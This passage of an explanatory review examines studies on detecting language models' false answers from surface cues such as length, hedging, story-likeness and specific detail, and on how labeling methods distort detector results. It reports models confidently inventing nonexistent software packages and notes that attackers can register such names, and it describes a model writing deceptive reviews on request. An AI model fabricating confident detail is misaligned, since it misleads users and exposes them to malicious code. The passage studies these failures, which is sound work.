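Factual questions can supply the missing true statements, because a model gets some of them right. Lee, Arockiaraj and Jin (2023), in *Linguistic Properties of Truthful Response*, put about 800 questions to four versions of GPT-3, from the small Ada to the large Davinci, and limited each answer to 50 tokens. They used software to measure 220 features of each answer, such as the number of adjectives per sentence. For each version, they trained a classifier on 80% of the answers to separate true from false, and tested it on the rest. This was the right detection task because the true and false statements came from the same model.

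Lee and colleagues report 75.6% accuracy on Davinci's answers and conclude that it may be possible to detect truthfulness without evaluating content. However, they counted 642 of Davinci's 836 answers as false, so labeling every answer false would have been 76.8% accurate.

| Version of GPT-3 | Accuracy of the style classifier | Accuracy of calling every answer false |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 69.1% | 69.1% |
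| Babbage | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| Curie | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Davinci | 75.6% | 76.8% |

The classifier did better only on Curie, by about two percentage points, or about four of the roughly 165 answers in the test set.

Classifiers trained on one version also worked on the others. They scored between 75.6% and 76.5% on Davinci's answers and between 67.5% and 69.1% on Ada's, whichever versions they were trained on. Lee and colleagues took this as evidence that all four versions produce similar writing. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers labeled nearly everything false, since their scores are close to the share of false answers from the version being tested. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers were often biased towards one label and that the lopsided data are a significant limitation.

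They then tried 500 elementary science questions from a dataset called OpenBookQA. A classifier trained and tested on these answers was right 72% of the time. But when the researchers trained a classifier on one set of questions and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 26.1% in one direction and 23.5% in the other, far worse than guessing. This is probably because most of Davinci's science answers were true while most of its answers to the first set were false, and each classifier kept predicting the label that was more common in its training set.

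None of the 220 features was a strong cue. The best one on the first set was the variety of adjectives, which correlated with truth at 0.11 in GPT-3's answers. Given the share of false answers, that is a d of about 0.27, similar to a typical single LIWC cue in people. But with 220 independent features and 800 answers, chance alone would usually produce a correlation of about 0.10 in at least one of them. The direction also contrasts with the finding that adjectives were more common in ChatGPT's invented reviews than in people's reviews.

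On the science questions, numbers and named entities were more common in false answers, with correlations with truth of about −0.16 and −0.15. This is the opposite of what the verifiability approach predicts for people, and it fits the observation by Kalai and colleagues that models give specific details when they guess. However, these are total counts, so they also rise with answer length. The pattern was also inconsistent across question sets, because the equivalent cue on the first set, mentions of nationalities and of religious or political groups, was slightly more common in true answers.

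That first set came from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans on which false answers often repeat popular misconceptions. Unlike an invented lighthouse keeper, a misconception is something the model has learned from people who believe it, so there is no gap in its information for the wording to reveal. The test also counts "I don't know" as truthful, so a style classifier could gain accuracy by recognising non-answers, which would not help it tell true assertions from false ones.

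### Story-like replies

Sui and colleagues trained a classifier on Reddit posts to estimate the probability that a text is a story, and used this "narrativity" score on three collections of replies from conversations. In each collection, the replies labeled as hallucinations had the highest average score. One might have expected a model's true statements to be more story-like than its false ones, because coherence, reported conversation and unexpected complications count toward an account's credibility in CBCA and also make for a good story.

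They give averages and standard deviations, from which we can calculate effect sizes. In the FaithDial collection, for example, the averages were 0.620 for hallucinated replies and 0.518 for truthful ones, and the pooled standard deviation was 0.181:

d = (0.620 − 0.518) / 0.181 = 0.56

The table leaves out replies that were only partly hallucinated.

| Collection | Who wrote the replies | Hallucinated | Truthful | d | AUC |
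|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated replies to order; the truthful ones are reference answers | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The largest effect, a gap of 0.56, comes from FaithDial, the collection with no machine text. People wrote its original replies, and other people marked those that weren't grounded in the knowledge supplied for the conversation. A reply such as "I walked that trail with my brother last summer" would be story-like and ungrounded, but it could be true. Sui and colleagues also counted replies labeled "generic" or "uncooperative" as truthful, and such replies are seldom story-like. The gap may therefore reflect how chatty people were more than whether their statements were false.

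BEGIN contains output from GPT-2 and two other early systems, mixed with human replies, so a difference in narrativity could arise if the models both hallucinated more and wrote in a more story-like way than the humans. HaluEval is the only one of the three datasets in which a model wrote all the hallucinated replies, and there the effect nearly vanishes, with an AUC of 0.53 (guessing would give 0.5). Even that small difference is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT was instructed to produce the hallucinations and did not write the replies they were compared with.

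The relationship between narrativity and hallucination becomes statistically significant when the data are pooled, but it is still not very useful. In a regression on 43,842 replies, moving from the lowest possible narrativity score to the highest multiplied the odds of a hallucination label by about 1.9, and few replies have scores nearly that far apart.

Sui and colleagues also describe hallucinated output as more coherent than truthful output, which would challenge CBCA more directly. But their supporting regression relates coherence to narrativity, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004. If we treat that roughly as a squared correlation, the correlation is about 0.06. Using the earlier formula for a signal that passes through an intermediate step, the largest narrativity effect would then produce a difference in coherence of only 0.06 × 0.56, or about 0.03 standard deviations. This result doesn't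 support reading coherence as a sign of either error or truth.

### Deception on request

Researchers can also ask the same model for both true and false texts. Papantoniou and colleagues had Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, write truthful and deceptive versions of reviews and opinion pieces, each about 160 words long, in five languages. They also had it paraphrase truthful and deceptive texts written by people. In both tasks, they prompted the model to use the appropriate linguistic markers.

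The machine-written deceptive versions tended to have vaguer words, more adverbs, simpler language, more positive emotion and more present-tense verbs. The truthful versions had longer words and sentences, more negative emotion and more past-tense verbs. The researchers counted only moderate or larger effects, with r of at least 0.3, which is a d of about 0.63 for groups of equal size. Eight of the ten human datasets they used for comparison contained no cue that strong.

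Gemma's lies therefore looked more like textbook lies than human lies do, probably because the model had learned common descriptions of how liars write and followed them. The cues in its lies also changed little when the prompt told it to write as a native speaker from a particular country, although the cues to human lies vary between cultures.

The labels record which instruction Gemma received and have little to do with whether the review was true. A language model had made up the names of most of the products and places under review, so Gemma's "truthful" review of an imaginary restaurant was as false as its "deceptive" one. A detector that separated the two would only be detecting an imitation of lying.

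Detectors trained on human lies did not transfer well even to Gemma's imitations of them. Papantoniou and colleagues trained several language models on ten English datasets of human deception and tested some of them on Gemma's texts. On paraphrases, which keep much of the human wording, a detector built on Gemma did better with this training than without it. On the freely written reviews, the trained detectors mostly scored near or below the baseline, with one exception in Italian, even though the cues in these reviews were strong by the standards of human lies.

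The researchers also prompted two models to list the cues behind their verdicts on human texts. Both often listed pronouns and sentiment, but neither used its cues effectively to tell truthful texts from deceptive ones. Llama 3.1, one of the two models, sometimes listed features that were not among the options it had to choose from. A chatbot's explanation that a text "lacks sensory detail" is therefore weak evidence that missing detail is a sign of deception.

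Paraphrasing can also hide human lies. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a trained classifier tends to label models' paraphrases of human statements as truthful.

### Explanations of wrong labels

The most promising result comes from a study that was not designed to detect deception. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, 2026) gave transcripts of maths lessons to GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These models are newer than those in the hotel and GPT-3 studies but no longer the latest. Each model labeled teachers' remarks with one of six teaching moves, such as restating a student's words or pressing for reasons, and briefly explained its choice. Trained educators had already labeled the same remarks, so the researchers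 could tell which of the models' labels were wrong.

They then trained classifiers to predict from the explanation alone whether the label was right. The best one was correct for 81.1% of 6,110 unseen explanations. Its published precision and recall imply that about 54% of these belonged to the more common class, so always giving the same verdict would have scored about 54%. This classifier clearly did better than that strategy, unlike the GPT-3 classifiers.

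Ahtisham and colleagues compared explanations of correct and wrong labels by counting words in four LIWC-based categories. Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more insight words, such as "think" and "realize". Explanations of correct labels contained more causal words, such as "because". The two groups did not differ reliably in contrasting words, such as "but" and "however". Explanations of wrong labels were also longer for most of the teaching moves.

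This pattern is closer to the honest mistakes of Schooler's misled witnesses than to lies. The result for insight words matches what Reality Monitoring predicts, while the result for tentative words is the opposite of what CBCA's criterion for self-doubt predicts.

But the word counts may not measure what their category names suggest. Ahtisham and colleagues quote one of Gemini's explanations of a wrong label as an example of leaking uncertainty. It describes a teacher clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" because the object is floating. The doubt is about an object in the maths lesson, and the explanation expresses none about the label. Insight words have the same problem. In another explanation of a wrong label, "thinking" refers to the students' thinking, which the teacher asked about.

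Causal words may also reflect the subject matter. "Because" and "justify" were good signs for the label "pressing for reasoning", but a teacher who presses for reasoning is asking students to justify something, so an explanation that mentions justification names the feature that makes the label correct. For the label "restating", "verbatim" was a good sign and "rephrase" was a bad one. One wrong explanation for that label describes the teacher repeating part of a remark while "changing the words", which is not restating. A reader with the coding manual could catch this error by comparing the explanation's content with the definition, which is a useful check but a different one from judging whether the prose sounds invented.

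The difference in causal words is also tiny in practice. Explanations of correct labels averaged 0.18 causal words per 100 words, and explanations of wrong labels averaged 0.12. If a typical explanation has about 20 words, causal words would appear about once in every 28 explanations of correct labels and once in every 42 explanations of wrong ones.

Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from how the researchers split their data. They assigned explanations to the training and test sets at random, keeping the share of correct labels equal in both. Because several models had labeled the same remarks, GPT-5's explanation of a remark could be in the training set while o3's explanation of the same remark was in the test set. A classifier could then learn that remarks about a particular topic, such as floating objects, tend to get wrong labels, and appear to have learned a general sign of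 error. Keeping all the explanations from a lesson in the same set would rule this out.

The classifiers' performance also varied between models. The best classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, exceeded 0.85 for o3 and GPT-5 but reached only 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that as models write more fluently, their explanations of wrong labels look more like their explanations of correct ones.

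## Surface features that track false model answers

In the study of maths lessons, wrong labels tended to come with longer and more tentative explanations. Other researchers have also looked for patterns in models' errors instead of starting from theories of human lying. Length has the best results so far, while story-likeness was almost useless when a model had written all the false replies. The evidence on hedges, numbers and names is harder to interpret.

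### Length

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, about 11,600 questions from three standard sets and asked for answers as brief as possible. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the reference answer and marked it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. The researchers then tested how well various signals predicted these marks. The table gives AUCs averaged over the three sets, for a prompt that included five sample questions with answers.

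| Signal | What it requires | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | One answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | Repeated sampling | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of the ten lengths | Repeated sampling | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated sampling | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | Repeated sampling and internal states | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.635 |

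Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar's group, compares the meanings of sampled answers. EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states differ across sampled answers. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

Incorrect answers tended to be longer than correct ones, the opposite of the pattern in human lies. Length alone did as well as EigenScore and better than perplexity at detecting Mistral's incorrect answers, but did worse than every other measure in the table on Llama's. Length is also the only one of these signals that a person can use with just a single passage. When the prompt contained no sample answers, length had an AUC of about 0.64 for both models.

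Some of the more complex methods may succeed partly because they track answer length. EigenScore values correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

A problem with these figures is that Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris", so length should pick out refusals easily, but a refusal isn't a false statement. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in one set, NQ-Open, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labeled as hallucinations. Length had an AUC of 0.686 on that set. An AUC is an average over the hallucinated items, so we can work out how low it could be for Llama's real errors. In the extreme case, every refusal was longer than every correct answer and contributed a perfect 1:

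0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × x = 0.686, so x ≈ 0.57

Length may therefore have been only slightly better than chance at finding Llama's false answers. But refusals can't explain the result for Mistral on another set, TriviaQA, where length had an AUC of 0.729, its best on any set. Mistral refused only 11 of the 3,842 questions, and those refusals made up about 1% of the answers labeled as hallucinations.

The labeling method can also create a length effect. Many earlier studies judged answers with ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer. If someone asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference answer is "1813", a full sentence that gives the author and the correct year scores low because of its extra words. When the prompt had no sample answers, length predicted Mistral's supposed hallucinations with an average AUC of 0.908 using ROUGE labels,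 but 0.644 using GPT-4o-mini's labels for the same answers. Janiak and colleagues also had people judge 200 answers on which the two methods disagreed, and they agreed with GPT-4o-mini much more often than with ROUGE.

Length has also predicted hallucination well in longer texts. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave 856 chest X-rays to six models that can read images. They used three prompts: describe all the findings, say whether one particular finding is present, and suggest possible diagnoses. They counted an output as hallucinated if it reported a finding that wasn't there or left out one that was. Length alone predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.782 across 15,408 outputs. Hallucinated outputs averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for clean ones.

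Much of this result comes from mixing the prompts. The yes-or-no prompt produced short outputs with relatively few errors. The diagnosis prompt produced long ones, and for every model that writes free text, at least 96% of them contained an error. A long output was therefore likely to be wrong partly because it was likely to be a diagnosis. Within a single prompt, the AUC for length was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions, where longer answers were slightly less likely to be wrong.

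The mix of models could explain nearly all of the 0.789 AUC. One of the six, BiomedCLIP, matches the image to a list of findings instead of writing prose. Its outputs averaged 128 characters, while every other model's diagnoses averaged at least 1,399. Based on the published error rates, BiomedCLIP produced about two-thirds of the clean outputs for this prompt. If length only distinguished BiomedCLIP's outputs from the rest, the AUC would still be about 0.77. Wang and Li also calculated AUCs for each model separately, the highest being 0.908, but these combine all three prompts, so none of their figures is for a single model on a single prompt.

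The X-ray labels also include omissions, which made up 30% of the individual errors. No reader could find these in the wording, because the statements are missing.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, analyzed summaries and other responses that models had based on documents in the prompt. Human annotators had marked every part of a response that the document contradicted or didn't support. The team counted a response as hallucinated if it had at least one such mark, even if the marked statement was true. For Llama-2-13B, the share of hallucinated responses rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest fifth. Length predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 uncertainty measures in the study. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, with the same kind of material, the AUC for length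 was only 0.60.

### More claims, more chances to be wrong

In both the X-ray study and the document study, one error was enough to label a whole response as hallucinated. Longer responses usually make more claims, so they have more chances to contain an error. If each claim has a probability p of being false, and errors occur independently, then the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is:

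1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false, regardless of the answer's length. An answer with 5 claims then has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance. If half of a model's answers made 5 claims and half made 20, length would predict which answers contained an error with an AUC of 0.71, similar to several of the results above. This would be true even if the model wrote the same way when it was right and when it was wrong.

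The same formula shows what it would take to explain the rise from 27% to 85% in this way:

ln(1 − 0.85) / ln(1 − 0.27) ≈ 6

If the error rate per claim was constant, the longest responses must have made about six times as many claims as the shortest, which is possible if the responses ranged from brief answers to long summaries. If the longest made only three times as many, something else must have contributed. Longer responses might come from harder tasks, or the model might become less reliable as a response goes on.

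Janiak and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They suggest that a model adds context and elaboration to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that early errors lead to more errors, which other researchers have called snowballing. If so, length would be a real sign of invention, because claims in long answers would be less reliable than claims in short ones. The number of claims is also a less convincing explanation for their data than for summaries, since an answer to a trivia question may contain only one. But harder questions may also have longer answers, which would link length to error without any elaboration.

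Agnimo and colleagues divided the responses into five groups by length and found that length was close to useless within them, with average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Responses in the same group have similar lengths, so length would predict little whichever explanation is right, and the result doesn't settle the matter in favour of counting. Grouping by length is better for testing whether another cue adds anything to length.

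Several controls together would settle the question:

- Researchers would label each claim instead of each answer, and compare the error rate per claim in long and short answers. If counting is the whole explanation, the two rates should be equal.
- They would compare answers of different lengths from the same model to the same question. Differences between models, prompts and the difficulty of questions would then cancel out.
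- They would leave out refusals and omissions, and use a method of marking that doesn't penalise extra words.

Researchers could also set answer length by asking for five facts about a subject in one condition and twenty in another. But a request for twenty facts may push a model beyond what it has learned, so a higher error rate would show that forcing longer answers causes errors, not that length is a sign of errors in ordinary answers. Comparing answers whose lengths differ by chance avoids this problem.

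How well length predicts a bad answer also depends on how "bad" is defined. One task in the study by Agnimo and colleagues required long encyclopedic answers, and an answer's score rose with both the share of its claims that were supported and the number of supported claims, up to 32. For Llama-2-7B, length had an AUC of 0.48 on this task, no better than guessing. A long answer with thirty correct facts and two errors would score well under this measure, even though it fails the "any error" standard.

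If longer answers contain more errors only because they make more claims, length would be a reason to check more of a long answer, but not to doubt any particular sentence in it. Cutting the answer in half would lower its risk of containing an error but leave each remaining claim as doubtful as before. The invented lighthouse keeper appears in a two-sentence answer that makes only about five claims, so a detector based on length would rate it as fairly safe.

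### Hedging

A hedged statement isn't a model confabulation as defined here, but doubt elsewhere in an answer, or in other answers to the same question, might still be a sign of one. Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on those other answers.

One study tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model got a question wrong, the study repeated the question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. None of these variations added a hint. The study labeled each error as a semantic illusion (the model was right under some variation), a confabulation (it was always wrong and never expressed doubt) or expressed uncertainty (it was never right but expressed doubt at least once).

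They assigned these labels twice, first with instructions that only asked for an answer, then with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Seven of the 14 methods they tested were detectors that use some measure of uncertainty. The table shows how common each label was and how often these seven detectors missed it, on average.

| Label | Share of errors, no invitation | Share of errors, with invitation | Missed, no invitation | Missed, with invitation |
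|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 36% | 36% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% | 34% | 50% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 23% | 31% |

Inviting the models to admit doubt moved most of the apparent confabulations into the "expressed uncertainty" category. The models often admitted doubt when invited but rarely did so unasked, so the absence of a hedge in an ordinary answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. The category overstates the models' candour, though, because a single "I don't know" among all the variations was enough to qualify.

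The detectors flagged expressed uncertainty most often and gave it the highest average hallucination scores, 0.61 without the invitation and 0.57 with it. They missed 34% of confabulations without the invitation and about 50% of those that remained after it. The detectors saw only the original questions, which were the same under both labeling schemes, so the rise came from the relabeling. Errors about which the model admitted doubt when invited no longer counted as confabulations. The detectors were better at catching those errors than the ones that remained.

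Results varied greatly between methods around these averages. For the 50% figure, the standard deviation across the seven detectors was 34 percentage points, so some must have caught most of these confabulations while others missed nearly all. The remaining confabulations were only 4% of the errors of two small models. It is risky to assume the same figure for the much larger models that most people use.

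Kim and colleagues also grouped the detectors by the kind of uncertainty they measure. Verbal signals, which come from doubt in the model's output, were the best at detecting expressed uncertainty and the worst at detecting confabulations. Signals from the model's internal states did best on confabulations. However, the verbal group contained only two methods, one of which the researchers also counted in the internal group. Verbal signals also did poorly on confabulations partly by definition, because the researchers excluded a question from that group if the model expressed doubt even once under any variation.

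Asking a model to state its confidence as a number instead of a phrase doesn't seem to help much. When Kim and colleagues asked models for a confidence score between 0% and 100%, they usually gave high scores to their wrong answers. Scores near zero appeared mainly when the model had declined to answer, which a reader could see without the score. In the X-ray study, Qwen2-VL claimed 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and Wang and Li found hallucinations in 74% of those. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence was much closer to its actual accuracy, so how useful these scores are depends on the model.

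### Numbers, names and confident detail

Psychologists' methods for detecting lies generally treat specific details, such as times and checkable facts, as a sign of truth, but language models often make errors in such details.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, looked at model-written text that earlier researchers had divided into single facts and checked. They used software to label the names, dates and numbers in each fact, and calculated how often each type appeared in a false one. Numbers and dates had especially high rates, and people and man-made objects also had notable rates.

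This measure is rough because it counts every entity in a false fact as an error. If a model wrote that Williamina Fleming joined the Harvard College Observatory in 1879, only the year would be wrong, but her name and the observatory's would also be counted as errors. The true error rates for names may therefore be lower than the measured ones.

Numbers are also more likely to be wrong because precise statements are easier to get wrong, regardless of how a model behaves when it lacks a fact. Suppose a model has learned only that an event took place in the 1880s. It will always be right if it gives the decade, but wrong nine times out of ten if it picks a year from that decade at random. Kalai and colleagues' example of birthdays works the same way. A person who guessed a year would do no better, but people who are asked for an account can leave the year out, while a model under pressure to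 answer may still give one.

A high error rate for dates helps readers decide what to check first. It doesn't mean that a passage full of dates is more likely to be false than one without them, because the number of dates depends largely on the subject and the request. The correct biography of Fleming and the invented one of Honora Tillbrook each contain five dates. The GPT-3 answers discussed earlier gave only inconsistent evidence that true and false passages differ in how many dates they contain.

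Invented detail is easier to identify in programming, because anyone can check whether a software package exists. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, and others named a package or feature that doesn't exist. They gave these requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models hallucinated ungrounded code or claims in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. Of the hallucinations, 66% were confident fabrications with no caveat, which is about 36% of all responses.

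One request mentioned a deadline and asked how to use a package called dotenv-vault-lite, which doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an installation command, an example, a list of options, a second version in another programming language and security advice. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate overall, described another nonexistent package as coming from Microsoft. A rater using the verifiability approach would give credit for that detail because anyone could check it, but Dasu and colleagues point out that the famous name removes the reader's reason to check.

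A checkable detail in a person's account carries risk for that person, but the risk of an invented package name falls on the user rather than the model. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent, and anyone who then follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's code.

Dasu and colleagues found that stronger models hedged more often, warning that a package might not exist but then writing the code anyway. Such a warning is a good reason to check. The smallest models fabricated plausible packages and features in 88% of cases, and models with at least 80 billion parameters still did so in 61%.

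These rates are weak evidence about ordinary programming, because all 270 requests contained a trap. Much of the invented detail also came from the user's request. Models caught 86% of misspelled package names but accepted 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%. Similarly, in the stop-sign experiment, some false memories seemed to include a detail taken from the question.

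The study included 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to them. Researchers could use those responses to test the human rule directly, by counting the options, version numbers and named sources in each model's descriptions of real packages and comparing the counts with those in its descriptions of invented ones. False answers can be very detailed, but we don't yet know whether they are more detailed than true ones.

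Models that read invented text don't seem to find much in the style either. Qiu and colleagues had models write encyclopedia entries about things that don't exist, such as ceremonies in a "Kingdom of Virell", and asked 14 models whether each entry was false. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best at finding errors in entries about real subjects, answered "uncertain" for 93% of the invented English entries and called the other 7% false. Gemini 3 Flash called 88% of them false. But the set contained no true entries, so Flash may have rejected any subject it didn't recognise. If so, it would also reject a correct entry about an obscure astronomer.

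For real subjects, the researchers had models plant errors in true passages. In the examples where a reasoning model found one of these errors, it used knowledge of the subject. For instance, it rejected a sentence about Samsung televisions because the sentence named LG's operating system. The planted errors made little difference to how predictable the text was. The English passages had an average perplexity of 12.1 with errors and 11.1 without them. Errors that arise naturally might leave stronger or weaker traces.

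### Signals that a reader can't see

Detectors with access to the model can use three further kinds of information. Repeated sampling shows whether the model gives the same answer each time. Token probabilities show how likely each word in the answer was, according to the model. Internal states are the numbers the model computes while producing each token, including attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text.

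Agnimo and colleagues compare all three, along with length. The table gives AUCs for Llama-2-7B on four tasks. For the questions about invented things, an error means the model didn't point out that the thing doesn't exist.

| Signal | Short factual answers | Long encyclopedic answers | Questions about invented things | Responses based on a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
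| Repeated sampling: semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities: probability of the whole answer | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Internal states: AttentionScore | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

On short factual answers, repeated sampling and token probabilities were clearly better than length. On responses based on a document, both were close to chance and length did better. AttentionScore was the best of the four on that task, but its advantage may come partly from length, because it adds up a quantity over all the tokens and its scores correlated with length at 0.61 across the study.

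No signal was reliable everywhere. When Agnimo and colleagues ranked all their measures on one task and then on another, using the same model, the two rankings were almost unrelated. The average rank correlation was between 0.09 and 0.13, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Their models are now old, but the result suggests that a detector that works on one kind of text may not work on another.

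The signals also fail on different errors. Repeated sampling can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, so it suits semantic illusions better than confabulations in Kim and colleagues' sense. Internal states may still contain some trace of such a mistake, but only someone who can run the model can access them. A reader who has only the passage can sometimes put the question to the same model again, if they know what the question was and which model wrote the passage.

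Comparing answers with a reliable source worked far better on short questions than examining their wording. Agnimo and colleagues included AlignScore, a program that estimates whether one text supports another. Its AUC was 0.91 when it compared Llama-2-7B's short answers with the reference answers. This result is partly circular, because the judge that labeled the answers had used the same references, but it gives an idea of how much information the wording alone leaves out.

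## Testing a cue and reading a positive result

Length and hedging were associated with errors in some models and tasks but not in others, so anyone who wants to rely on a cue has to test it on the model they use. Suppose a maritime museum uses a model to answer visitors' questions about lighthouses. A curator suspects that the model uses vague words like "around" and "various" more often when it is wrong, and wants to check.

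### Collecting natural errors

The curator should start with the model's ordinary answers to visitors' real questions. Having a model insert mistakes into correct answers would be quicker, because each mistake would already be labelled. Qiu and colleagues used inserted mistakes in their test because natural errors are infrequent, hard to predict and costly to label. When errors are rare, a test on ordinary answers gives a less precise result. If only 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a cue with a true AUC of 0.60 could easily score anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68 by chance.

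Inserted errors carry the style of whoever inserted them, and a cue may pick up that style. The usual sign is a very high score that drops sharply on ordinary answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors, including one of their own that uses a model's internal states. That detector had an AUC of 0.96 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers, but only 0.62 when the model under test answered freely. A program that compared only the words of the true and false answers scored 0.98 on the original HaluEval data. The original set-up also put both answers in the prompt, so the inserted errors may not explain the whole drop.

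Qiu and colleagues defend inserted errors as a practical substitute for natural ones. Across 14 models, those that scored higher on the paper's test also tended to be better at detecting natural errors. This supports using the test to rank models as fact-checkers, but it doesn't show that natural and inserted errors are worded alike, because a model that knows the facts can catch both.

A middle way is to make the model's own mistakes more likely. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe one collection whose makers withheld a document the model needed, and another whose makers chose real questions that were likely to cause errors. Harder questions produce more of some kinds of mistake than others. The curator could use them to gather errors faster, but not to estimate how often the model is wrong.

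### Labeling each claim

Next, someone who hasn't seen the vagueness scores has to check each claim against the station records. A cue that works on whole answers but fails on single claims probably only tracks how many claims each answer contains.

The results also depend on how the rater splits the text. In the Harrow Point answer, only the keeper's name is wrong. One rater might list five claims, of which only "the last keeper was Thomas Aldous" is false. Another might write the fifth claim as "Thomas Aldous retired in 1958", which makes two of the five false. A rater who counts sentences will find one of two false, and a rater who gives the whole answer a single label will call it false. The same text therefore has an error rate of 20%, 40%, 50% or 100%. Belikova and Rykov warn that results from different splitting rules aren't interchangeable, so the curator should write the rule down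 before anyone starts rating.

Even people who agree that a text contains an error may disagree about where it is. Belikova and Rykov reanalysed 154 answers in which several people had marked the false parts. They compared each person's markings with what most of the others had marked. The average F1 score was 0.65 when they gave credit for overlapping characters, but 0.29 when they required the markings to start and end in the same places.

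Claims that can't be checked because the records are missing need their own label. If the rater counts them as false, and the model writes vaguely about poorly documented lighthouses, vagueness will look like a sign of error even when the claims are true.

### How automatic labels change the result

Checking answers by hand is slow, so researchers often label them with software, using either word overlap with a reference answer or a second model as judge. *The Illusion of Progress* shows, in its results for Mistral 7B, that this choice can change which detector looks best. Both columns use the same responses to 3,610 questions, and only the labels differ.

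| | Word-overlap labels | Model-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labeled correct | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| AUC of answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| AUC of EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| AUC of perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| AUC of semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With word-overlap labels, length was the best of nine signals and semantic entropy was sixth, but the two swapped ranks with the judge's labels. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 articles on fact-checking with language models, points out that overlap scores don't measure factual correctness.

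Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why some labeling errors do more damage than others. If the errors have nothing to do with the cue, they only pull its AUC towards 0.5. When a share *a* of the "false" labels and a share *b* of the "true" labels are wrong at random, the result is:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

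If 15% of the items under each label were mislabeled, a cue with a true AUC of 0.70 would score 0.64. Such errors make a cue look weaker than it is, but they don't favor one cue over another. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports that noisy labels hinder detection.

The problem is more serious when the labels and the cue share a bias, as word-overlap scores and answer length do. Santilli and colleagues confirmed this with four models and four sets of questions. Length did well as a cue when answers were labeled by word overlap, but came last when they were labeled by model judges. Four people also labeled each of 450 answers, and the model judges' labels matched theirs best.

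That makes a model judge the better automatic choice, but it carries a particular risk when testing linguistic cues. Santilli and colleagues suggest that an answer's vocabulary or style may influence a judge. If the museum's judge tends to mark vague answers as wrong, vagueness will predict the judge's labels even if it doesn't predict actual errors.

A model judge can also get a high F1 score when its labels are unreliable. In the chest X-ray study, Wang and Li compared a model judge with human labels on 210 outputs and reported an F1 of 0.907. Calling every output hallucinated would have given an F1 of 0.90, and the judge came close to doing that. It labeled as hallucinated 34 of the 38 outputs that people had found clean. Cohen's kappa was 0.15, which Wang and Li attribute to the scarcity of clean outputs. That scarcity does lower kappa, but a judge that gets most clean outputs wrong is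 a poor source of labels for true statements. Their main results use a keyword method that agreed with people much better, with a kappa of 0.87.

The curator should therefore have people label a sample that includes plenty of true claims, and should report the judge's errors on true and false claims separately. It may also help to show the judge some human-labeled errors on the same material, as FaithJudge does in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

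### Matching true and false claims

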